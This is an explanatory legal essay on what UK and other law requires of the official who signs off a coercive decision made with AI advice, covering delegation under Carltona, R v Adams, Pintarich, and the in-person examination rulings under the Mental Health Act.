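# What the law requires of the person who signs off on an AI-assisted coercive decision

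## Coercive decisions, the people the law names to make them, and the AI that advises them

A coercive decision takes away or restricts a person's liberty, bodily integrity or legal entitlements without needing their agreement. Examples include arrest, detention in a psychiatric hospital, a prison sentence, immigration custody, an injection given despite a patient's refusal, and an order to repay benefits with a penalty. A patient who enters hospital willingly under a detention order is still subject to a coercive decision, because the order would have held if she had refused. A bank's refusal of a loan is not coercive, because the applicant had no entitlement to the money.

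Many laws allow a coercive decision only if a particular human has judged the case. The statutory decision-maker is the person or office the law names to do this. The sign-off is the act by which they adopt the decision as their own, usually by signing a form or confirming an entry on a screen. Signatories have always had help from colleagues and advisers, and courts long ago worked out how much they may accept. Software now provides some of that help by scoring the person subject to the decision, proposing what to do with them, or writing the document that the official signs. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, has opened a project on automated decisions by public bodies. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the project starts from the view that public law developed to hold human officials accountable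 and was not designed for automated systems.

### Why the law wants a person there

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons a regulator might put a human into an automated process. Some, such as preserving jobs or slowing things down, have little to do with the individual case. For coercive decisions, the reasons that matter most are expertise, accountability, and giving the affected person someone to talk to.

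Expertise here largely means noticing relevant facts that the system doesn't take into account. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is fine for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can see that. The wording of legal tests often calls for this kind of judgment. In his lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, doubts that AI is yet suited to deciding whether someone is "of good character" or poses a "danger to the community".

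Michigan's unemployment agency used a system, MIDAS, that could make findings of benefit fraud without a human reviewer. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking their wages and tax refunds when they did not reply. Crootof and colleagues recount that a later audit found 93 percent of the automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. So the reviewers probably helped, but the error rate was still higher than any court would tolerate. Expertise is also the reason for requiring a human signature that is most exposed to progress in AI. If a system came to predict violence better than any psychiatrist, the case for the signature would have to rest mainly on the other two reasons.

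Accountability means that a particular person has to answer for the decision. Sales observes that if the person Parliament chose passes the decision to someone else, the chosen person has not made it and may avoid a responsibility that was theirs. Answering for a decision usually involves explaining it. In *Doody*, which Sales cites, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set a prisoner's tariff, the minimum term to serve, had to show "how his mind is working". Without that explanation, a prisoner can hardly tell whether there is anything to challenge.

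A named human is also a convenient person to blame. Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, whose 2017 collision killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it, and the notice showing which station had control was in type too small for them to register. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to build a modified version of the same system and install it on its destroyers over the next decade. A doctor or police officer who signs under a system they did not choose and cannot inspect could end up in much the same position as the captain.

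The remaining reason concerns the person subject to the decision. A hearing gives the decision-maker information, but Sales also sees value in being listened to by a fellow human being. He adds that predictive models mostly rely on the assumption that people will go on as they have before, which leaves out their capacity to change. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the argument from dignity, in which a human presence in itself makes the decision more humane, from a weak form, in which the human has to do something for the person, such as taking in their circumstances or hearing their objection. The weak form seems the better guide to sign-offs. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who reports worsening suicidal thoughts while an AI system labels the risk as low. The patient does not benefit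 from having a human doctor if the doctor goes by the label.

### Why prescribing belongs with detention and arrest

Most prescribing is voluntary, and patients can choose not to take the medicine. It belongs here because the law reserves a dangerous power to one professional's judgment. The government guidance *Medicines reclassify your product* (2025) explains that a medicine is prescription-only in the UK if, among other grounds, it could endanger health even when used correctly without a clinician's supervision. Regulation 214 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, *Sale or supply of prescription only medicines*, prohibits anyone from selling or supplying such a medicine except on the prescription of an "appropriate practitioner", meaning a doctor, a dentist, or one of a few kinds of nurse, pharmacist and supplementary prescriber. The prescriber's signature is therefore a sign-off in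 the same sense as the signature on a detention form.

Detained patients can lose the freedom to refuse treatment. Section 63 of the Mental Health Act 1983, in *Part IV Consent to Treatment*, allows treatment for a patient's mental disorder without consent if the approved clinician in charge gives or directs it, though some treatments fall under stricter sections of the Act. The same clinician may decide not to use this power. In *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v MC*, a detained man of 53 refused insulin, among other things, and his clinician decided against imposing treatment, although the man's health might go on declining and he might die. *High Court lawful not to force treatment on a detained patient*, a note by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that the hospital trust asked the High Court to declare that decision lawful and Mrs Justice Morgan agreed.

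### What the law asks of the signatory

The legal requirements fall into three kinds. They come from different bodies of law, and meeting one does not mean meeting the others.

Some rules, such as section 63 and regulation 214, name the person who must decide. If someone else decides, good reasoning does not make the decision valid.

Other rules set out what the named person must do or believe before acting. A police officer making an arrest commonly needs reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a judge or official often has to be satisfied of some fact. Under section 12 of the Mental Health Act 1983, the medical recommendations for a compulsory admission must be signed by practitioners who have "personally examined the patient". The Divisional Court has held that this means attending in person, as Local Government Lawyer's *Divisional Court finds Mental Health Act assessments require physical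 attendance* reports. Because such rules govern what happens before the signature, a correctly completed form does not make up for a missing examination.

The newest rules focus on the automated process and how much human involvement it needs. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the safeguards in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act apply where "meaningful human involvement" is absent. Canada grades government systems by their likely impact and, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

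Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these demands by asking what would happen if the human did nothing. The human is a gate if there would be no decision, and a switch if the system would carry on and the human could only stop or change the result. Someone whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate even if they click "approve" on every case without judging any of them, but Baum and Laux conclude that holding this position does not make someone an overseer. They think a well-prepared supervisor outside the decision chain may protect people better than a perfunctory approver inside it.

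That may well be right as a matter of design, but it does not help much where a statute names the decision-maker, because a good supervisor elsewhere in the organisation cannot make up for judgment that the named doctor or minister did not exercise. Conversely, a junior official might study a case closely enough for the process not to count as solely automated, but still have no power to decide it.

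### What the machine supplies

Madeira and colleagues reported in October 2026 that AI is increasingly part of risk prediction, triage and clinical documentation in psychiatry. These correspond to the three kinds of AI help that matter here: a score, a recommended outcome and a drafted text. Each kind leaves the signatory with a different amount of work.

A risk score is a number or category, computed from data about a person, that estimates how likely a future event is. In psychiatry, that event may be suicide. The score usually comes from what *AI and mental healthcare* (Gardiner and Mutebi, 2025) calls predictive AI, which finds patterns in past records and applies them to a new case. Even if a patient's score of 20 percent is exactly right, it doesn't establish that she should be detained. The signatory still has to work out what else could keep her safe, how much harm detention would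 do, and where the law sets its threshold.

When an AI system recommends an outcome, much of the weighing has already been done. A triage system sorts patients by urgency or by the service they should go to, so somebody (or some pattern in the training data) has determined how to weigh the likelihood of harm against the drawbacks of acting. The signatory can agree or disagree. In practice, a risk score can easily become a recommendation. If a designer colours every score above 20 percent red and adds the words "assess today", the score is now a recommendation, although the calculation is the same.

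Generative AI produces new text in response to an instruction. In a clinic, it may write a consultation note or a summary of a long file. Courts and patients read written reasons as evidence of how the decision-maker thought, but a language model can write plausible reasons for a decision before anyone has thought about it. A draft therefore carries risks even though the clinician can edit every word. A summary also determines what the signatory knows about the case. Baum and Laux propose a test that fits here: could the human have formed the same judgment by independent means? A doctor who has met the patient and then reads an AI summary probably could. A doctor who has only the summary cannot take account of anything it leaves out.

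### How a sign-off becomes empty

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Even a conscientious doctor may spend an hour on a file and still explain away the one entry that contradicts the machine's score.

Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation without assessing it. People can do this without trusting the machine. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites research that attributes rubber-stamping to a lack of time, context or skills to decide the individual case. It adds that some people follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The practice is older than computers. Sales gives the example of a Home Secretary who abdicated his power by acting as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice.

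Clinicians have a further reason to go along with the system. Madeira and colleagues point out that once a hospital presents a tool as validated, a psychiatrist may feel exposed when departing from it without recording why, and equally exposed when following it leads to harm. They fear that clinicians will stay formally responsible but defer to the system in practice.

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that the human reviewer rejects or changes. If a reviewer sees 1,000 recommendations and changes 50, the rate is 5 percent. The rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If exactly 50 of those recommendations were wrong, a careful reviewer might find and correct all 50. A reviewer who changed 50 at random would have the same override rate, but would on average correct only two or three errors and spoil 47 or 48 sound recommendations. A rate near zero is also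 ambiguous, since it could come from an excellent system or from a reviewer who has stopped checking. When a reviewer keeps agreeing even though the system flags its own prediction as uncertain, *Unequal Uncertainty* rightly calls this only "consistent with rubber-stamping", not proof of it.

Two doctors can therefore sign the same form after seeing the same recommendation, even if one examined the patient, considered the score and came to agree with it, while the other only glanced at the screen. The form doesn't show this difference, and the patient is in a locked ward either way. This raises the question of when a signature represents a judgment.

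## Working out whose decision it is

One has to know whether the right person signed before asking whether the signature represents a judgment. The sentence in the statute that confers the power usually has the statutory decision-maker as its grammatical subject and gives the state of mind that person has to reach. If an Act allows detention "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone is dangerous, a risk score can be part of what the Secretary of State considers, but the Secretary of State still has to reach the conclusion. The hospital's form or the police force's software won't settle whose decision it is, since whoever designed it may have misread the law.

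A person to whom Parliament has given a discretion must ordinarily exercise it themselves unless the statute lets them delegate it. They may take advice, and staff may gather facts and draft papers.

Some schemes make it hard to tell whose decision it is. The UK's Immigration and Asylum Bill would move certain bail decisions to a new non-judicial body, while ministers could influence its timetable and the factors it weighs. Platt (2026) argues in *Liberty by Nobody?* that the bill spreads responsibility for keeping someone detained among so many people that no one is clearly answerable for the decision. A court would presumably still look for the adjudicator who refused bail, though that adjudicator might have had little say over how the question reached them.

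### When an official may decide for a minister

Ministers are the main exception to the rule against delegating a decision. During the Second World War, a civil servant in the Ministry of Works and Planning requisitioned a factory. The regulations gave that power to the Commissioners of Works, headed by the minister, and the company, Carltona Ltd, argued that a commissioner had to consider the matter in person. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 1943. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", so Parliament could not have expected ministers to make every decision themselves.

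Under the Carltona principle, officials may normally exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona?*, describes the official as the minister's alter ego, whose decision is in law the minister's own. Strictly speaking, then, the minister isn't delegating the power, so needs no document handing it over, and remains answerable to Parliament for what the official does. Lord Greene added that a minister would also have to answer for giving important work to someone too junior to do it competently.

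This reasoning also limits the principle. The case note *Carltona – A Matter of Intention* points out that the principle does not apply where statute makes the person exercising the power independent of the minister, because the minister cannot answer for someone they do not control. Courts have applied similar reasoning outside government departments, including to the police, but a doctor whom an Act requires to examine a patient is in a different position from a minister with thousands of files.

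Parliament can also exclude the principle. Sometimes it does so expressly, as in section 30 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires the Secretary of State to take the decision to issue certain warrants "personally". More often the reader has to infer whether Parliament has excluded it. In *Oladehinde*, the Home Secretary had authorised immigration officials to decide whether to issue notices of intention to deport. The people facing deportation argued that the Immigration Act 1971 kept the minister's powers separate from those of immigration officers. As the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) recounts, three other provisions of the Act expressly barred anyone acting under the minister's authority from using the power. The provision on these notices had no such words, and the House of Lords concluded that officials could decide.

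In *Doody*, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to explain a life prisoner's minimum term. The case also raised the question of whether junior ministers could set that term, as they had for some prisoners. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Staughton accepted that the decision was very important to the prisoner but concluded that junior ministers could make it. There had been 274 mandatory life sentence cases to consider in 1990 alone, nothing in the Act required the Home Secretary to act in person, and junior ministers had the same advice and were also answerable to Parliament. The House of Lords agreed with his conclusion.

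### R v Adams: making an order and signing it

Internment in Northern Ireland was detention without trial. Under a 1972 Order, it began with an interim custody order, which lasted up to 28 days unless the Chief Constable referred the case to a commissioner. After a referral, the person remained in detention while the commissioner decided whether to release them or make a longer-lasting detention order.

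On 21 July 1973 a Minister of State, who ranks below a Secretary of State, signed an interim custody order for Gerry Adams, later the president of Sinn Féin. A commissioner decided that he should stay in custody. Adams tried to escape that December and again the following July, and received sentences of 18 months and three years. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion, released under the government's 30-year rule, in which a legal adviser to the Attorney General warned that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each case himself. There was no evidence that William Whitelaw, the Secretary of State in 1973, had considered Adams's case, and both sides argued the appeal on the assumption that he had not.

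Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, began with the wording. Article 4(1) allowed the Secretary of State to make an order where it appeared to him that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. Article 4(2) required a Secretary of State, Minister of State or Under Secretary of State to sign it. Lord Kerr thought the drafter must have deliberately separated making the order from signing it. He also noted that the document to be signed was an order "of the Secretary of State", and thought a junior minister could hardly be signing the Secretary of State's order if he had made it himself.

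Lord Kerr then considered the seriousness of the power, which allowed detention without trial, possibly without limit. In *Doody*, by contrast, a court had convicted the prisoner before a minister fixed the term. A judge in an earlier case about winding up companies had held that the seriousness of a power was irrelevant to who could use it. Lord Kerr disagreed, but he treated seriousness as evidence of what Parliament intended, not as a separate rule.

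Lord Kerr answered the workload argument by pointing to Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974 and considered every interim custody order himself. Lord Kerr saw no reason why Whitelaw could not have done the same eight months earlier. The order was therefore invalid and Adams's detention unlawful, so he could not be guilty of trying to escape from lawful custody. The court quashed both convictions.

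For other statutes, Lord Kerr provisionally favoured an open-ended approach that considers the framework of the legislation, its language, and the gravity of the consequences. He doubted that there was a legal presumption in favour of Carltona but did not decide the point. The three factors came from *McCafferty*, a Northern Irish case in which a junior minister revoked a prisoner's release licence and the prisoner's challenge failed. So a threat to liberty does not by itself mean that the minister must decide in person.

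### The case against the judgment

Richard Ekins, an Oxford law professor, and Sir Stephen Laws, formerly the government's chief legislative drafter, attacked the ruling within weeks. Their paper, *Mishandling the Law*, offers another explanation for the separate signing clause. Under Carltona, any suitable civil servant could have made the order. On their account, the drafter required a minister or the department's most senior official to sign so that senior people would control internment without the Secretary of State having to consider every order. They add that the Attorney General had told Parliament that anyone authorised to sign could also make an order. Lord Kerr excluded the parliamentary statements because they were not clear enough.

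In a foreword to the same paper, Geoffrey Cox, a former Attorney General, asks what purpose the junior minister's signature served under the court's reading. If the Secretary of State had already decided, the junior minister, still a senior politician, was signing only as a rubber stamp, and Cox cannot believe the drafter wanted that.

These are good arguments about the text. The phrase "of the Secretary of State" is also weaker evidence than Lord Kerr thought, since under Carltona a junior minister's order is the Secretary of State's order. His remaining arguments are that internment is a grave measure and that article 4(1) could have named the junior ministers but did not.

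The dispute over workload is partly about evidence. Howell, the last surviving minister from the 1973 team, recalls in *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020) that Whitelaw was often in London. A junior minister at Stormont would frequently review the grounds, usually after talking to Whitelaw by telephone. Howell is sure that the two would have discussed detaining Adams, but the junior minister's signature was thought to be enough, so there was no reason to record Whitelaw's part. An electronic approval log can leave the same gap if it records who pressed the button but not who considered the case.

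Opinions differ on how far the ruling reaches. Lock (2020), in *The Gerry Adams judgment*, notes that on a narrow reading it concerns only a repealed Order, but he expected its remarks on gravity to expose other decisions by officials to challenge. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court justice, thought the ruling had left the law in "an awful mess", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *New Episode of Law Pod UK* (2020). Daly replies that courts had long accepted that a statute could exclude Carltona by implication, and that gravity and administrative burden had been part of the reasoning in earlier cases. He regards the doubts about a presumption as non-binding side remarks. Daly's account of the principle seems fairer, even to a reader who thinks Lord Kerr misread the 1972 Order.

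### Parliament's attempts to reverse it

Parliament first tried to undo the effects of *Adams* in 2023, by validating the old custody orders and blocking claims based on them. According to *Legislating about Gerry Adams and Carltona* (Ekins and Laws, 2025), the Northern Ireland High Court declared the provisions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights in February 2024, because they interfered retrospectively with ongoing proceedings without adequate justification. The new government dropped the appeal that July.

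Its replacement is in the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill. As Northern Ireland Secretary, Benn (2025) explained in a written statement, *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill*, that clauses 89 and 90 would treat a junior minister's order as having always been the Secretary of State's. Adams and others in his position would receive no compensation. Benn argued that the grounds for detention were sound and that the Secretary of State would have reached the same decision on the same material.

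The statement also wrongly attributes the ruling to Whitelaw's failure to sign the order personally, an easy mistake to make about any sign-off. Article 4(2) expressly allowed a Minister of State to sign. The order failed because Whitelaw was required to consider whether to make it and, on the facts both sides assumed, had not done so. His signature alone would not have met that requirement.

When MPs and peers questioned him in April 2026, Benn accepted that the 2023 provisions had failed partly because they looked like a move to deny people compensation. He said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) that the new clauses concentrate on correcting the court's interpretation, and that he was "reasonably confident" they would work. The bill is not yet law. MPs passed it at third reading by 330 votes to 178, The Irish Times' *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles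 Bill to deal with legacy of conflict* (2026) reported in October. The Lords second reading was on 2 December, according to 4ni's *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026), and The Irish Times reported that the bill passed that stage despite a Conservative amendment.

As Benn describes them, the clauses cover only interim custody orders. Ekins and Laws had proposed a broader rule for any statute that gives a minister a function and lets someone else sign. Without such a rule, lawyers interpreting other powers will still have to apply Lord Kerr's three factors, whether or not the bill passes.

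### Whether the decision can pass to a machine

In *R v Skinner* (1968), an early Carltona case involving a machine, the court held that the Home Secretary did not have to approve breath-testing equipment personally, even though a faulty device could lead to an innocent driver's arrest. An official could approve it on his behalf. This is very different from allowing a device to exercise the Home Secretary's own powers.

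Part of Lord Greene's reasoning would also apply to software, because a minister can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad system much as for choosing an incompetent official. But Lord Greene's principle was about "responsible officials of the department", people who can themselves weigh a case and explain what they did. A program that issues an order without any official considering it does not fit that description, however accurate the program is.

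The Full Court of Australia's Federal Court faced a related problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered information into a template system, which generated a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum by a certain date and describing the sum as including estimated interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later told him he still owed interest, and he argued that the letter had recorded a decision to waive the rest.

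Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that there had been no such decision. In their view a decision ordinarily needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how governments now make decisions, which may involve no human thought. He also objected to letting an authority present something to a citizen as its decision and then disown it because of what an official had or hadn't thought.

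The majority's test protected the tax office here, and Pintarich lost even though he had no reason to doubt the letter. The same test could help someone challenging a detention order. If a system issued the order and nobody had reached a conclusion, there would be no decision to justify the detention. The order might also fail under Justice Kerr's approach, because a court could accept that a decision existed and still find that the wrong decision-maker had made it. *Pintarich* is a tax case and does not bind British courts, but its distinction between a conclusion and the document expressing it is close to the one in *Adams*.

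Legislatures can avoid the problem by authorising a computer to make the decision. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows the Secretary of State's decisions under the main benefits legislation to be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The officer responsible for the computer need not look at the individual claim.

Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make decisions under designated parts of migration law, chiefly those on visas. Through a legal fiction, the minister is then "taken to have" made those decisions. It is less clear whether the minister is also taken to have been "satisfied" of something when another provision requires it. Section 495B allows the minister to substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working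 correctly.

Neither section gives a general power to let software decide, and the British one gives no such power to a psychiatric hospital or a police force. The British section also suggests that Parliament says so expressly when it wants to authorise a computer to decide, although that inference is weaker between two unrelated Acts than between neighbouring sections of the same Act, as in *Oladehinde*.

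Recent reform has dealt more with disclosure. From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies certain uses of personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Readers of such a policy may learn that a program was involved, but the policy does not give the program legal authority to decide.

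### A checklist for reading a power

1. Find the provision that confers the power, and note whom it names and what that person must do, believe or be satisfied of.
2. Look for words that settle who may act, such as "personally", a bar on people acting under the minister's authority, or an express permission to delegate.
3. Read the neighbouring provisions. Check whether they separate making a decision from signing it, and whether they restrict delegation in some places but not others.
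4. If the power belongs to a minister, consider whether Carltona applies, taking account of the gravity of the consequences and whether the minister could realistically decide every case. If it belongs to anyone else, start from the assumption that they must act themselves.
5. Check whether any provision authorises a computer to make this particular decision. If none does, treat the system's output as advice, and identify the person who must reach the conclusion.

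## Detaining a patient: the doctor's examination in person

The Mental Health Act 1983 divides the decision to detain a patient in England and Wales among several people, none of whom is a judge. It also requires those who sign to have met the patient, so a doctor cannot lawfully sign on the basis of a file alone, however good it is.

Mr Justice Lane (2023) sets out the scheme in *Derbyshire Health Care NHS Trust v Secretary of State*. A hospital may hold someone for up to 28 days for assessment under section 2, or for up to six months for treatment under section 3. The patient's nearest relative or, more often, an approved mental health professional must first make an application. Local authorities approve these professionals, who are usually social workers and never doctors. Two doctors must support the application with signed recommendations, although in an emergency one is enough to begin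 with. One doctor needs special experience of mental disorder, and the other should already know the patient if that is practicable. The completed application gives the hospital's managers authority to detain the patient.

Section 11(5) bars anyone from applying unless they have "personally seen" the patient in the 14 days ending on the date of the application. Section 12(1) requires the recommendations to come from doctors who have "personally examined" the patient, together or separately, so neither doctor can rely on the other's examination.

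### Blank certificates and Hall v Semple

The word "personally" goes back to scandals over private asylums. Some Victorian doctors signed blank certificates of insanity and left the asylum's proprietor to fill in the patient's name. In *Hall v Semple* (1862), a man sued a doctor who had certified him insane. The doctor admitted that his only evidence was what the man's wife had told him.

These are different failings. Nobody with medical training assessed the patient whose name went on a blank certificate. Hall's doctor may well have formed an opinion, but he based it on someone else's account. Forbidding doctors to delegate would stop the blank certificates, but it would not have helped Hall, who needed a doctor to examine him in person.

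A barrister cited both examples in *Devon Partnership* (2021), a case brought by an NHS trust. The judges accepted the general point that Parliament had added the words because doctors were certifying patients they had not attended.

### Devon Partnership: why a video call was not enough

Until 2020, people working under the Act generally understood sections 11 and 12 to require a visit. Early in the pandemic, NHS England and the health department advised that a video assessment might satisfy the Act in some circumstances, but warned that only a court could settle the question. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Devon trust had only once used video to examine a patient for detention. The trust's lawyers said doctors had to choose between examining remotely, which risked a claim for false imprisonment, and attending in person, which risked spreading the virus.

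The trust asked the Divisional Court for two declarations, one for the doctors and one for the applicant. Each would have allowed a remote assessment if the professional, applying the guidance, judged it sufficient in that case. The health secretary agreed with the trust, so the court appointed a barrister, Jonathan Auburn, to present the opposing arguments. The court refused both declarations for six reasons.

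In Britain, judges generally hold the power to deprive people of their liberty. When Parliament gives that power to someone else, courts read its conditions "particularly strictly". The judges in this case started from that principle and considered everything else in light of it.

The trust wanted the court to interpret the two words in "personally examined" separately. On its reading, "examined" could include a video call, and "personally" meant only that the doctor had to carry out the examination themselves. The judges thought this artificial and read the phrase as a whole.

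They also distinguished a medical examination from a consultation. Parliament would have assumed that the doctor was physically present when it passed the 1959 Act that the 1983 Act consolidated. Auburn had listed things a psychiatrist might notice in the room, such as shaking, scars from self-harm, the smell of alcohol or poor hygiene. The doctor might also need to take the patient's temperature or blood pressure to check whether a physical illness was causing the symptoms.

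The trust's fallback argument was that the doctor should decide when a visit was necessary. The judges replied that a doctor who had not visited might lack the cues that would show a visit was needed. Even if video is good enough for 19 patients in 20, the doctor can't tell from the call which patient is the exception. This seems to me the best argument in the judgment, because it does not depend on video being bad in general.

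Courts sometimes apply old words to new technology, but the judges declined to do so here because Parliament had meant these words to be restrictive.

Their two remaining reasons concerned the proper role of a court. First, the Act's Code of Practice called for direct personal examination, and even the pandemic guidance preferred it. Second, Parliament had shown that it could amend the Act for the emergency, with changes it could hold in reserve or limit in time, whereas a court's interpretation would apply indefinitely. Auburn had warned that trusts under financial pressure might eventually outsource assessments to UK-qualified doctors abroad.

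The judges acknowledged the difficulties their ruling would cause and left them to Parliament. According to The BMJ (2021), the health department said NHS England would revise its guidance.

### Derbyshire: renewing a detention

Detention under section 3 ends after six months unless the responsible clinician, who has overall charge of the patient's case, renews it. Section 20 requires the clinician to "examine" the patient during the last two months of the period. The clinician must also consult others involved in the treatment and get written agreement from a colleague in a different profession. The first renewal lasts six months, and later ones last a year.

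Section 20A sets a similar rule for extending a community treatment order, under which a patient leaves hospital on conditions and can be recalled. Neither section contains the word "personally", and after *Devon* people disagreed about whether the omission mattered. NHS England suggested that hospitals might stop all remote examinations as a precaution. The association of adult social services directors thought video might still be suitable for extending a community treatment order.

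The dispute reached court because of a man known as PQR. In 2020 a psychiatrist who was shielding from Covid-19 reviewed his community treatment order by telephone, and the order continued. When PQR later challenged it, the First-tier Tribunal, which hears mental health cases, held that it had no power to decide whether the order was valid. The Upper Tribunal dismissed his appeal. Meanwhile the Derbyshire trust asked the High Court what the Act required.

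The trust argued that *Devon* depended on the phrase "personally examined", so a section with only "examine" could allow video. Lane disagreed, reasoning that Parliament cannot have added "personally" to rule out video, because nobody could have examined a patient that way in 1959. Parliament added the word to stop the doctor from sending someone else. The requirement to be present must therefore come from "examine", which also appears in sections 20 and 20A.

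I find this convincing, though it fits a little awkwardly with the refusal in *Devon* to split the phrase. It also makes the law easier to apply, because there are now two separate requirements: the doctor must be present and must be the one who examines the patient.

The trust also argued that renewal was safer than admission because the responsible clinician already knew the patient. Lane pointed out that the clinician might be a locum or might have taken over the case just before renewal. Admission requires recommendations from two doctors, whereas renewal requires a report from only one responsible clinician, and a later renewal can last twice as long as the original detention. Lane saw no sign that Parliament wanted a less effective examination at renewal.

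Finally, Lane considered whether "examine" had come to include video as technology improved. He required general agreement that a remote examination would always be as good as one in person, and found none. The charity Mind had surveyed 1,914 people about remote mental health support and interviewed 11 in depth. Some described calls that crashed, and others worried that relatives could overhear them. Mind's barrister acknowledged the limits of this evidence, but the trust, not Mind, had to show general agreement.

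That test is very demanding. Few new methods are better than the old one for every patient, and a hurried examination in person is not always good either. The test is easier to defend as a rule about who should change the law on detention than as a finding about video examinations.

### The order that Lane would not rule on

The trust had also asked whether a clinician must examine a patient face to face before making a community treatment order. Section 17A, which governs these orders, does not mention an examination. It requires the clinician to be of the opinion that the patient meets certain criteria, and an approved mental health professional to agree in writing.

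Lane refused to answer. He thought a clinician might sometimes need to be in the room to form a proper opinion, but he had no facts from which to work out when. He expressly accepted that the law remained uncertain. So *Derbyshire* neither allows nor forbids clinicians to make these orders remotely.

PQR did not get a ruling on his own telephone review. Lane said that PQR would have to seek judicial review, where the delay might count against him.

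### The case for remote assessment

The trust had good practical arguments. Some of its patients had moved far away, and a long journey for either side could waste time. Its barrister, Fenella Morris, argued that making someone who was doing well at home return to hospital for an examination could be inhumane. She cited another case in which the evidence showed that even attending as an outpatient would set the patient back. Lane accepted that a remote examination might sometimes be medically preferable, but did not think this could change what Parliament had meant.

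Morris also pointed to the tribunals that hear patients' appeals against detention. A tribunal's medical member may examine the patient by video, and the tribunal can then discharge the patient or leave the detention in place. Lane replied that Parliament's intention in section 20 could not be inferred from tribunal practice. That may be a sufficient legal answer, but the result is odd, because a cue missed over video could also lead a tribunal to keep someone in hospital wrongly.

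The most serious problem with requiring a visit is delay. The courts compared a video call with a visit, but sometimes no doctor can visit in time. The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland, in *Remote medical examination for Mental Health Act functions* (2026), describes islands with no suitably approved doctor, where bad weather stops the ferries. Staff may then use one emergency detention after another because nobody can carry out the examination needed for the next stage. A video call might well protect a patient in that position better than waiting for a visit.

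Even so, the Commission told doctors it could not advise that a remote examination would be enough for detention or renewal. No Scottish appeal court has decided the point. The Commission gives the English cases limited weight because, it says, they interpret "personally seen", whereas the Scottish Act uses "examine". That is true of part of *Devon*, but *Derbyshire* was decided on the word "examine" alone. The English reasoning is therefore closer to the Scottish question than the Commission suggests.

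### Strasbourg and Florida

The European Convention on Human Rights sets a minimum standard that differs from the English rule. In *Winterwerp v the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that, except in an emergency, a state may detain someone as being of "unsound mind" only if objective medical expertise reliably shows a true mental disorder. The disorder must be serious enough to justify confinement, and the detention may continue only while the disorder persists.

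In *Varbanov v Bulgaria* (2000), a prosecutor had ordered a man's confinement without consulting a medical expert. The court said that an expert must normally give an opinion beforehand, though in urgent cases it may come immediately afterwards. If an examination is impossible, for instance because the person refuses to attend, an expert must at least assess the file. In *Ilnseher v Germany* (2018), the court added that the expert's opinion must be sufficiently recent.

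The Strasbourg court therefore accepts an assessment on paper as a last resort, which section 12 does not, but it still expects a medical expert to make it. I infer that a risk score on its own, however accurate, falls short of the Convention standard, because the court refers in its cases to an expert's opinion. None of these three cases involved such a score.

Florida's law uses almost the same words as section 12 but reaches the opposite result on video. Section 394.467 of the Florida Statutes requires two professionals who have "personally examined" the patient to support involuntary placement in hospital, and it expressly allows them to examine the patient in person or by electronic means. The first reason in *Devon* was that someone other than a judge was taking away the patient's liberty. That reason has less force in Florida, where a judge decides on the placement after a hearing.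 Florida's law also shows that a legislature can require professionals to examine a patient "personally" and still accept video if it says so.

### What the Mental Health Act 2025 changes

The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, will tighten the grounds for detention through section 5. At present, a section 2 recommendation requires that the patient has a disorder that warrants detention and ought to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect others. Under the new test, there must be a prospect of serious harm unless the hospital detains the patient, and the "nature, degree and likelihood of the harm" must justify detention. Similar changes will apply to section 3 and to renewals.

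Section 5 changes what the doctor must conclude but not how the doctor must examine the patient. Section 19 covers remote examination, but only by second-opinion doctors, who certify certain treatments for detained patients. They will be able to use a live audio or video link to the extent they consider appropriate.

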